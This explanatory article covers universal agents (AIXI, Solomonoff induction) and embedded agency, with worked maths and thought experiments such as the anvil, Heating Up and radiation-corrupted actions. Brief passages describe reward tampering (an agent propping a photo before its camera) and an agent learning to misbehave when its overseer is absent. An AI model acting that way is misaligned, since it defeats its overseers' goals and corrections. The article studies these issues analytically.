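# Cartesian boundaries and self-modelling in universal agents and their neural approximations

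## Universal agents and the line between agent and environment

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment at once and initially gives more weight to the simpler ones. It adjusts the weights as observations and rewards come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. No physical computer can run it, but researchers use it as an upper limit for practical systems and to prove results about learning and planning.

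AIXI is outside the environment it learns about. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, but nothing in the environment can inspect, damage or copy it. Such an agent is usually called *Cartesian*, or dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Real agents are *embedded*, meaning that they are part of the world they predict. A robot's controller, for example, is a chip inside the robot and draws on the same battery as the motors. It is not obvious that a universal agent can accurately model itself, or other agents as capable as it is. It is also unclear how much of this difficulty carries over to neural networks, which approximate the same ideal of prediction by training on large amounts of data.

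### Solomonoff induction

AIXI rests on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. An unknown process produces a string of symbols, one at a time, and the predictor has to give a probability for each next symbol. The predictor begins with a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds to which it gives non-zero prior probability. Each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to every finite string $x$ and carries a prior weight $w_\nu$. The predictor's own probability for $x$ is the weighted average

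$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

So far this is an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Solomonoff turned it into a *universal mixture* by making the class enormous and deriving the weights from program length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the version with weights $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Each extra bit halves the weight, and no hypothesis in the class has weight zero.

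The same idea has a second form, which sums directly over programs:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains this as the probability that the machine $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when its program consists of random coin flips. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, so short programs dominate the sum. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. A function that allows this shortfall is called a *semimeasure*, and the theory uses semimeasures throughout.

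A toy version with three hypotheses shows how a posterior forms. Suppose the string is binary and the hypotheses are "always 1", "alternate, starting with 1" and "fair coin", with description lengths of two, three and three bits. The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after scaling to sum to one. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that symbol, then rescales.

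| Symbols so far | Always 1 | Alternate | Fair coin | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1 1 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 1 1 1 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

The forecast dips after the first symbol because "alternate" is still consistent with the data and now predicts a 0. The second 1 rules it out. From then on, the relative weight of the coin hypothesis halves at every step.

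If the true process is "always 1", the predictor's shortfalls from certainty are 1/8, 5/14, 1/18, 1/34 and so on, which add up to about 0.60 over an infinite string. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states the general theorem. For a deterministic process with prior weight $w$, the total shortfall is at most $\ln(1/w)$, which here is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For a random process $\mu$, a similar bound holds on average for a squared distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. With Solomonoff's weights, the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so in a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor's total error over all time is at most about 693. The predictor's forecasts approach the true probabilities, because an infinite sum of errors can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero.

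The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen, so a long stretch with few errors doesn't prove that learning is over. The complexity $K$ also depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but any given string has very low complexity on some contrived machine.

### From prediction to AIXI

An agent acts as well as predicts. At each time step $t$, it sends an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, which the agent reads before acting again. Each machine also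 has a work tape that the other cannot read or write.

An environment in this setting is a rule that takes actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar separates what the environment produces from what it receives. AIXI's mixture has the same shape as Solomonoff's, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a generalisation of Solomonoff's distribution that includes actions. For an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, the whole model fits on one line:

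$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

1. Take a complete sequence of actions and percepts from step 1 to step $m$. The part before $t$ is what really happened, and the rest is one possible future.
2. Find every program $q$ that prints exactly those percepts when it receives those actions, and add up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program that got any past percept wrong drops out here. All of AIXI's learning happens in this step.
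3. Multiply the result by the reward that this future contains.
4. Work backwards from step $m$. Wherever the environment moves, sum over the possible percepts. Wherever the agent moves, keep the action with the highest value. This alternation is *expectimax* planning.
5. Take the action that comes out on top, receive the real percept, and repeat the calculation with the longer history.

Exploration needs no separate rule, because if an untried action could reveal a better source of reward, the later maximisations already count the benefit of knowing. The resulting agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Other agents can still do better in some individual environments.

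The boundary between agent and environment enters the formula at $U(q, a_{1:m})$. The program $q$ has to print the percepts. It receives the actions ready-made, and no program ever has to print one. The contrast is plain next to a model of the whole history, actions and percepts together, which would have two kinds of factor:

$$\nu(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}\,a_i),$$

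where $h_{<i}$ is the history before step $i$. AIXI's hypotheses keep the second factor and leave out the first. A hypothesis gains nothing by predicting the agent's next move and loses nothing by failing to. Take two candidate worlds that yield the same percepts. In one of them a piece of machinery accounts for every action the agent has ever taken, and in the other the actions come from nowhere. The evidence of its own behaviour will never move AIXI from one to the other.

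An environment in this sense gives the probabilities of percepts conditional on actions, and Leike and Hutter state explicitly that it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Suppose an environment has two buttons and always returns the same percept. It assigns that percept probability 1 after either button, so the probabilities for the two cases add up to 2, whereas those in a joint distribution would add up to 1. They make sense only if something outside the model has already determined which button the agent pressed.

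The planning half of the formula has the same feature. The maximum at step $m$ ranges over every action, regardless of what has happened before. Some hypotheses describe an environment in which the agent's actions have no effect from noon onwards, but none includes an event that changes how the agent chooses. This omission is the basis for the well-known story of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head.

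### What the learning guarantees cover

Describing how strong these guarantees are requires two terms from computability theory. A function is *lower semicomputable* if some program can approximate it from below with estimates that only rise. The current estimate is always a lower bound, but nobody can tell how far above it the true value lies. A function is *limit-computable* if some program gives estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle on the true value, with no signal of when they have. Leike and Hutter report that Solomonoff's $M$ is lower semicomputable, but its prediction for the next symbol, a ratio of two values of $M$, is only limit-computable.

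AIXI is harder still to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that its standard form is not even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, no finite calculation can distinguish the tie from a tiny difference. Second, with an infinite horizon, the original definition of value conditions on the interaction continuing forever. An agent is limit-computable if it uses a recursive definition of value and accepts actions within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. Both versions need more computing power than the environments they consider.

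The convergence results rest on a property called *dominance*. One distribution dominates another if it never gives any string less than some fixed fraction of the other's probability. A mixture dominates each of its members, $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$, simply because $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ is one of the terms in the sum and the other terms can't be negative. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

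The left side is the mixture's total extra log loss compared with a predictor that knew $\mu$ from the start, where log loss is $-\ln$ of the probability given to what actually happened. This extra loss stays under a constant however long the string grows. In the toy example, the mixture's probability for an unbroken run of 1s never drops below 1/2, the prior weight of "always 1".

For an agent, dominance holds separately for each sequence of actions, and the penalties accumulate only along the actions the agent takes. AIXI's predictions are therefore guaranteed to become accurate only *on-policy*, for the actions it takes. Its off-policy predictions, about actions it avoids, may stay wrong forever. Suppose the left button always gives half a unit of reward. In world A, the right button gives a full unit every time. In world B, pressing the right button once ends all reward for good. If the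 prior odds are nine to one in favour of B, pressing right has about a fifth of the expected value of pressing left, so the agent presses left. Both worlds produce the same percepts after a left press, so the odds are still nine to one after a million presses. If A is the true world, the agent predicts every percept correctly but gets only half the reward it could.

Dominance also gives no useful bound when $w_\mu$ is zero, since $\ln(1/0)$ is infinite. The *grain of truth* condition rules this out by requiring the agent's prior to give non-zero probability to the process that generates its history, including any other agents that take part in it. This condition is very easy to meet for a lone agent in a computable environment, but hard to meet when the process includes something as powerful as the agent.

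### Actions as evidence and actions as interventions

Suppose a model does assign probabilities to the agent's own actions. It can then use a contemplated action in two different ways, which Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out formally. Their environment has a hidden state $s$ that may influence both the action $a$ and the percept $e$. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action as a piece of news about the hidden state:

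$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a).$$

Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention, for which the notation is $do(a)$. It cuts the link from the hidden state to the action and leaves beliefs about the state where they were:

$$P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent holds a kitten and must decide whether to pet it. Petting is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but infected people do it more often. In an invented numerical example, 10% of people have the parasite, 90% of those people and 30% of everyone else pet the kitten, petting is worth 1, and infection is worth −10. The evidential agent calculates that petting would raise its probability of infection to 25% and that refraining would lower it to about 1.6%. Its expected values are −1.5 for petting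 and about −0.16 for refraining, so it doesn't pet the kitten. The causal agent keeps the probability at 10% in both cases. Its expected values are 0 for petting and −1 for refraining, so it pets the kitten.

The causal answer looks sensible here, but Newcomb's problem favours the evidential agent. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The evidential agent takes only the opaque box and usually gets the million. The causal agent reasons that the contents can no longer change, takes both boxes, and usually gets a thousand. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions of the problem are common, since the predictor need only be somewhat better than chance if the stakes are high, and that AI systems are especially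 exposed to them because a predictor might read their source code.

The evidential approach extends to many time steps in two ways. The agent can condition on its next action alone or on its entire future policy, and Everitt and colleagues show that these are different decision rules. The causal approach has only one natural extension. Under either approach, the model must give every action a positive probability, because otherwise the agent would sometimes have to condition on an event of probability zero.

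AIXI is on the causal side, because its weight on an environment before step $t$ doesn't depend on the action it is considering, just as $P(s)$ doesn't. It goes further than the causal agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, because it doesn't treat even its *past* actions as evidence about the hidden state. All of their embedded agents do, so one that has already petted a dozen kittens has reason to worry. A model of the whole history also treats past actions as evidence, because after each action it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that using a universal mixture over whole histories therefore leads to a kind of evidential decision theory.

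### Trained networks and the mixture

A neural network can approximate a Bayesian mixture without listing the hypotheses, as *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the training procedure: draw a task $\tau$ from $p(\tau)$, draw a sequence $x$ from that task, adjust the network $\pi$ to reduce its log loss on $x$, and repeat. The network receives the sequence but not the task's label, so its training data follow the mixture over tasks, $\xi(x)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,p(x\mid\tau)$. The average log loss of $\pi$ on such data is the entropy of $\xi$, which training cannot change, plus $\sum_x \xi(x)\ln\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}$, which is zero if $\pi=\xi$ and positive otherwise. Only the mixture therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and a network that reaches it makes the same posterior-weighted forecasts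 as the table above, in a single forward pass and with no change to its parameters. Such a network is called an *amortised predictor* because the work of the Bayesian calculation was done in advance, during training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that some setting of the parameters must represent the mixture and training must find it, and that neither is guaranteed for real architectures. In an early test, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained and exactly optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) and found that they behaved alike. Later experiments used random programs as tasks, which moves the target towards Solomonoff's mixture. Each term in the sum above carries the factor $\xi(x)$, so a history that never occurs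 in training adds nothing to the loss, and the argument does not constrain what the network predicts after such a history.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts AIXI's situation with a real agent's through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the real world, inside the environment she wants to improve, so her decision is itself a fact about that environment. She is smaller than the environment and can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can improve herself, but things can also go wrong inside her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and give AIXI as the formal theory of them,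 but they know of no comparable theory for agents like Emmy.

Their contrast bundles together several difficulties that can occur separately. Three of them matter for universal agents and their approximations.

AIXI's formula assumes a permanent channel that carries actions out and percepts in, with a computation behind it that the environment can't touch. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as assuming that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. The assumption fails for a physical agent. Everitt and colleagues note that the environment may modify the agent's algorithm, so that it takes different actions from the ones it planned. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it. It is then unclear whether the agent's choice goes out through one channel or several. Adding more environments of the same type to the hypothesis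 class doesn't help, because each one would still take the agent's actions as its input.

AIXI is incomputable and its hypotheses describe only computable environments, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this as a basic shortcoming of the theory, and a diagonal argument makes it precise. Emmy has a related problem because the true world is too large for her to represent in full. Repairing the interface would not by itself add the agent to its own hypotheses, because a model can assign probabilities to the agent's actions and still contain no hypothesis that generates them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter encounter this when they extend the mixture to whole histories, and they treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary had chosen them. An ordinary neural network avoids the computability obstacle because a computer produces its outputs, but whether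 training has given it an accurate model of those outputs is an empirical question.

If two AIXI agents sit in separate sealed boxes and exchange messages, the interface is perfect and neither agent needs a model of itself. But each agent's environment contains the other agent, which is incomputable. The true environment therefore falls outside each agent's hypothesis class, which means that neither has a "grain of truth" and the convergence guarantee applies to neither. Enlarging the class to include AIXI isn't enough, because the optimal agent for the larger class is generally more powerful still and falls outside that class too. A solution needs a class that contains its own optimal agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) claims to provide such a class for embedded agents. It extends an earlier construction, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs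 that can themselves consult the oracle.

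## Thought experiments about agents that leave themselves out of the world

### The anvil

Suppose someone built AIXI, gave it a robot body and rewarded it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. One day it picks up an anvil and drops it on its head to see what will happen. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, used this story to argue that AIXI is the wrong ideal to approximate, however fast computers become. They criticized AIXI for immortalism, preference solipsism and an inability to improve itself.

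*Immortalism* means that AIXI cannot represent its own death. Each of its hypotheses is a program that turns actions into percepts, so when AIXI considers the anvil, it predicts what the camera will show and what reward will arrive afterwards. The critics argue that adding programs that stop would change little. Take a program that fits everything AIXI has seen so far, and a copy with an extra instruction to stop when an anvil lands. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the copy starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until an anvil lands, so no observation before then can change their relative weights.

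The charge is too strong if taken literally, because AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, and its missing probability can be read as the probability that the agent's experience ends. How AIXI accounts for this possibility depends on how value is defined. Under the original infinite-horizon definition, the agent plans as if its survival were certain. Under the recursive definition, a history that ends brings zero reward from then on, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1 but an attractive one if they are all negative.

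*Preference solipsism* means that AIXI cares only about its own reward signal. Once it understands the circuit that registers reward, it can get more by interfering with the circuit than by doing science. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent that earns reward when smiling faces appear on its video input. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. This is not a mistake by the agent's own standard. An agent with a perfect model of its own hardware would have the same incentive, so the problem does not depend on the agent leaving itself out of the world.

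On self-improvement, critics object that AIXI might learn all about the computer between its camera and its motors and still see no value in a faster processor, because none of its hypotheses makes its reasoning depend on that computer. Defenders answer that an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor, and that AIXI can see the value of better arms and cameras. The objection therefore applies mainly to approximations of AIXI, which have limited computing power. A self-model would probably help such an agent more with damage than with upgrades, because the agent can't work out in advance what a more capable version of itself would decide.

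### Learning not to drop it

AIXI researchers have also replied more generally that an agent that knows nothing about anvils may well drop one on itself, but so may a small child, and neither has to know its own algorithm to learn better. To the agent, death is almost the same as an endless run of black images with the lowest possible reward, which AIXI can predict. It can also learn from minor injuries. People similarly rely on pain to learn what is dangerous, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, although they know that they have bodies. On this view, AIXI needs a protected training period in which engineers punish it whenever it tries something dangerous.

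The critics doubt that punishment would teach the right lesson. An agent punished near a cliff edge may notice that the punishment always comes from a person with a button, and go back to the edge when nobody is there. It also learns only that approaching the edge slightly reduces its reward, so it can't rule out a large reward at the bottom. These are real difficulties, but an embedded agent could draw the same wrong conclusions from the same data.

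According to people who discussed the problem with him, Hutter doesn't expect it to matter in practice, because an agent will build a model of itself by watching itself through its own sensors. Just as a person writing a letter sees the hand, the pen and the words, AIXI would see through its camera a robot arm doing what it had just chosen, and would learn how the arm works and what breaks it. Hutter reportedly also points out that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. According to one account, though, AIXI might not learn to model the part of its hardware that produces and stores its actions.

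The anvil argument still has some force there. People have learned from brain injuries and electrodes that thinking depends on the brain. Whether AIXI could learn the same from gentle tampering with its hardware depends on what it does off-policy, after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. The standard definition doesn't specify this. In the simplest extension, AIXI takes the actual past actions as given, updates on the percepts that followed, and plans from there. It is then like a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through and learns nothing about the rules from the bad moves already made.

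Suppose engineers use an electrode to make AIXI throw a cup. AIXI records the throw as its own action and correctly predicts that the cup will break. No hypothesis loses weight for failing to predict the throw. However often the engineers repeat the experiment, AIXI never learns that physical events can change its choices, so it has no reason to think that dropping an anvil on it would change them permanently.

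### The Heating Up game

Soares devised another case in which the agent's hardware matters. In the *Heating Up game*, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and the prizes. The reward is 1 for P and 10 for X if the agent stays cool, and 0 for either if it overheats.

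Soares argues that no pairing of an agent with an environment, in Hutter's sense, can describe this game, because such an environment receives only the agent's actions. Suppose two agents output X at the same moment, one after a long calculation that generates a lot of heat and the other after finding the answer on a slip of paper. Hutter's framework must give them the same reward because their actions are the same, but in the game the first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. It is also hard to say how well an agent *could* have done. Whether a clever program can find X without overheating depends on the hardware, and if the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, it isn't clear what it would mean for the agent to output something else.

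Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn how those calculations affect its surroundings, including the thermometer. If it doesn't control them, the game punishes it for something it can't change, though it can still predict that it will heat up if it has some experience of similar situations. Which case applies depends on how much of the machine counts as the agent.

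A reader commenting on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), a short forum post about the paper, made the related suggestion that the computer could have sensors that detect heat from its own hardware. These would supply the missing percept but not the missing action, because an agent that runs the same exhaustive search at every step would see its temperature rise and have no way to stop searching.

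A trading game produces the same difficulty without heat. Another player will exchange goods worth \$100 for goods worth \$1, but only after inspecting the first eight registers of the agent's machine and finding a simple program that is certain to hand over the cheaper goods. A short hard-coded program can win this game. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, can't win it however long it trains. It searches only among programs up to a fixed length and running time, and it controls only one of the eight registers the other player inspects. Connecting its output to its own program would give it the control it needs, but the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* would not apply to it.

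### Radiation and corrupted actions

Wyeth suggests a better version of Heating Up, in which the heat causes the agent's hardware to make decisions the agent didn't intend. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case. A robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

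An example with invented numbers shows why. Cleaning the corridor yields a reward of 0.6 per visit. Cleaning a contaminated room yields 1, but half the time the radiation turns "clean" into "smash", which yields 0, so a visit to the room is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose AIXI's history records the actions it actually performed. After a hundred visits, the history contains about fifty cleanings and fifty smashings, and AIXI correctly concludes that cleaning yields 1 and smashing yields 0. When it plans the next visit, the maximum in its formula selects "clean" with certainty, so it values the room at 1. It therefore returns to the room and receives 0.5 on average, when it could have received 0.6 in the corridor.

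AIXI's beliefs about the room are all true, but it wrongly assumes that its next action will be the one it planned. Experience can't correct this assumption because AIXI doesn't predict its own actions, so it has no prediction that could turn out wrong. Wyeth sums this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

It matters whether an action is corrupted before or after the history records it. If a damaged wire turns "clean" into "smash" after the history has recorded "clean", the wire is part of the environment, and AIXI learns about it as it would any other part. AIXI's defenders rely on this when they argue that its hypotheses already include every computable interference with its actions. Their argument does not cover the radiation robot, because the interference happens before the action is recorded.

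### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth describes a repair that he devised with Hutter and now calls *hardened AIXI*, after the radiation hardening of electronics. Hardened AIXI ignores the recorded actions. At every step it goes back to the beginning and works out, from the percepts, what it would have chosen each time:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's ordinary rule for choosing actions, with a fixed tie-breaking rule. The agent then plans from a history that combines the recalculated actions with the real percepts. In the cleaning robot's history, it chose "clean" on every visit to the contaminated room and received a reward about half the time. The robot now estimates the room's value at 0.5, so it stays in the corridor.

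The same trick works for any computable corruption. Let $f$ give the probability that an intended action $a$ comes out as $a'$, which may depend on earlier actions and percepts. For any environment $\mu$, define a second environment $\mu_f$ that corrupts the actions it receives according to $f$ and otherwise behaves like $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

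Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions in $\mu$ then produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI with reliable actions in $\mu_f$. This is because the recalculated actions depend only on the percepts, so summing over the possible corrupted actions gives the right-hand side of the formula. The two agents therefore also have the same expected reward. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, which means that it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and AIXI can learn about the corruption as part of the environment.

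This suggests a way to keep AIXI from dropping the anvil. Engineers could interfere harmlessly with its hardware and let it watch the results. It would find that the robot arm sometimes fails to do what it chose, and that physical events inside a metal case predict these failures. From there it could infer that crushing the case might make the failures permanent. It would then protect the case, even though it has no hypothesis in which the case produces its choices.

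That last argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can recalculate its past choices exactly, which a real approximation of AIXI can't do. If the approximation gained computing power over time, its improved calculations would differ from some of its earlier choices, and it might treat its past mistakes as corruption. Perhaps it would then learn that more computing power reduces corruption and seek more computing power, but this is a conjecture. Hardened AIXI also learns about its hardware only when interference affects its results. Wyeth argues that an agent that predicts its own actions can handle most corruption without the patch.

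### An agent made of bits

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant, compares AIXI's model of its environment to something with a slot for the agent. Hardened AIXI keeps this slot, but Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes it in two stages. In their *space-embedded* model, the environment holds the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes a program for its next step and the environment determines which program it gets, but an external device with unlimited computing power still runs that program. In the *space-time-embedded* model, the environment also runs the program. The world is like a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes the agent's tape like any other, with no special interface.

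When an agent's program is part of the environment, no agent can match every other agent in every world, even in the long run. For any agent, there is a world that gives zero reward forever to that agent's code and full reward to all other code.

Orseau and Ring define the best space-time-embedded agent without mentioning actions or percepts:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

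The symbol $\pi_t$ stands for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the next contents, $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$. A designer picks the initial contents $\pi_1$, using at most $l$ bits, and the world determines everything after that.

Their example is set in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells. It scores 1 at every step that its "heart", a certain pattern inside it, survives, and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial arrangement of cells that keeps the heart going for the longest expected time. If the square is large enough, that arrangement may have to detect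 and dodge gliders. The heart can drift away from the original square, and after a few steps there may be no clear line between the agent and its surroundings.

An agent in such a world changes the world by thinking, so when it calculates the consequences of its actions, it has to include the effects of that calculation. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by comparing candidate agents from the outside. They compute the value of each possible $\pi_1$ and select the one with the highest value. The selected agent may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether doing so increases its value.

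Other researchers also object to this outside comparison. According to MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant complain that the approach defines an agent's intelligence through a super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent can't step outside the world. The approach keeps the Cartesian boundary but moves it between the designer and the world. Soares objects that the designer must supply $\rho$, which already contains all the relevant beliefs about the world, so the model explains little about how an agent inside the world could learn them. Orseau and Ring concede that they have very little insight into $\rho$.

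Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The definition of $\pi^*$ implies almost nothing about what a good $\pi_1$ would look like, and it has no counterpart to the theorem in AIXI's framework that bounds the total error of an agent's predictions.

### Which failures come from the boundary

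We can separate the causes by imagining AIXI's computer in a sealed bunker, controlling its robot over a perfectly reliable radio link. The Cartesian assumption is now true, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

The radiation problem, which comes entirely from the boundary, disappears. Radiation can still damage the robot, but only after AIXI's choice has entered its history, so AIXI learns which rooms to avoid.

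The anvil no longer threatens the agent, but it can still destroy the only robot. AIXI gets only one chance to learn this by experience, as with the button that might permanently end all reward. If the prior odds had been nine to one in favour of the world where the button is harmless, the agent would have pressed it and, in the other world, lost all future reward. Any learner can make such an irreversible mistake, whether or not it has a model of itself. The boundary makes the original anvil case worse because an unhardened AIXI can't treat harmless tampering with its hardware as a warning.

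In Heating Up, the bunker keeps the heat away from the thermometer, so the boundary is part of the cause. Limited computation is the other part, since the agent heats up only because it has to compute its answer. Self-improvement also matters only to an agent with limited computing power, and such an agent would want a faster processor even in the bunker. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address such problems, because an agent with unlimited computing power never needs to ration its thinking or use a calculator.

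The bunker does nothing to prevent reward tampering. The robot can still hold a photograph in front of its own camera, and a better self-model would give the agent no reason to put the photograph down.

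## Proofs that a universal agent falls outside its own hypotheses

Even if AIXI were sealed in a bunker that made its Cartesian assumption true, it would still be missing from its own hypotheses. This follows from a short diagonal argument about prediction that doesn't involve actions or rewards.

### A sequence that defeats the mixture

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, build a binary sequence one bit at a time from the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture $M$:

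$$z_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } M(1\mid z_{<t})>\tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule always picks a bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most 1/2. If $M$ gives more than 1/2 to the bit 1, less than 1/2 is left for 0. The probabilities multiply, so $M$ gives the first 100 bits a probability of at most $2^{-100}$.

Suppose that a hypothesis in the class had weight $2^{-50}$ and predicted every bit of $z$ with certainty. By dominance, $M$ would give the first 100 bits a probability of at least $2^{-50}$, which is about $10^{15}$ times the maximum above. So the class contains no such hypothesis. A lower weight only delays the contradiction, which occurs at bit 1,001 for a weight of $2^{-1000}$.

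Every computable sequence has a hypothesis of positive weight that predicts it with certainty, so $z$ can't be computable. If $M$'s forecasts were computable, $z$ would be too, so the forecasts aren't computable, which is what Leike and Hutter wanted to prove.

No hypothesis in the class predicts $z$ much better than a fair coin does. Every hypothesis $\nu$ with weight $w_\nu$ satisfies $w_\nu\,\nu(z_{1:t})\le 2^{-t}$, so a hypothesis of weight $2^{-50}$ can beat the coin by at most 50 bits of log loss over the whole infinite sequence.

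Take the toy mixture of "always 1", "alternate, starting with 1" and "fair coin". Its first forecast gives 1 a probability of 7/8, so the rule outputs 0. That eliminates every hypothesis except the coin, which gives 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, so the rule outputs 1 from then on. The resulting adversary, 0111…, is very simple, and we can add it to the class. If the new hypothesis has a description length of four bits, the four weights become 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The forecast for a first 1 is now 7/9, so the rule outputs 0. The forecast for the next 1 is 3/4, so the rule outputs another 0, which eliminates the new hypothesis. The new adversary is 00111…, which is also outside the class. Solomonoff's class includes every computable sequence, but no computer can calculate that mixture's forecasts, so its adversary is incomputable and still outside the class.

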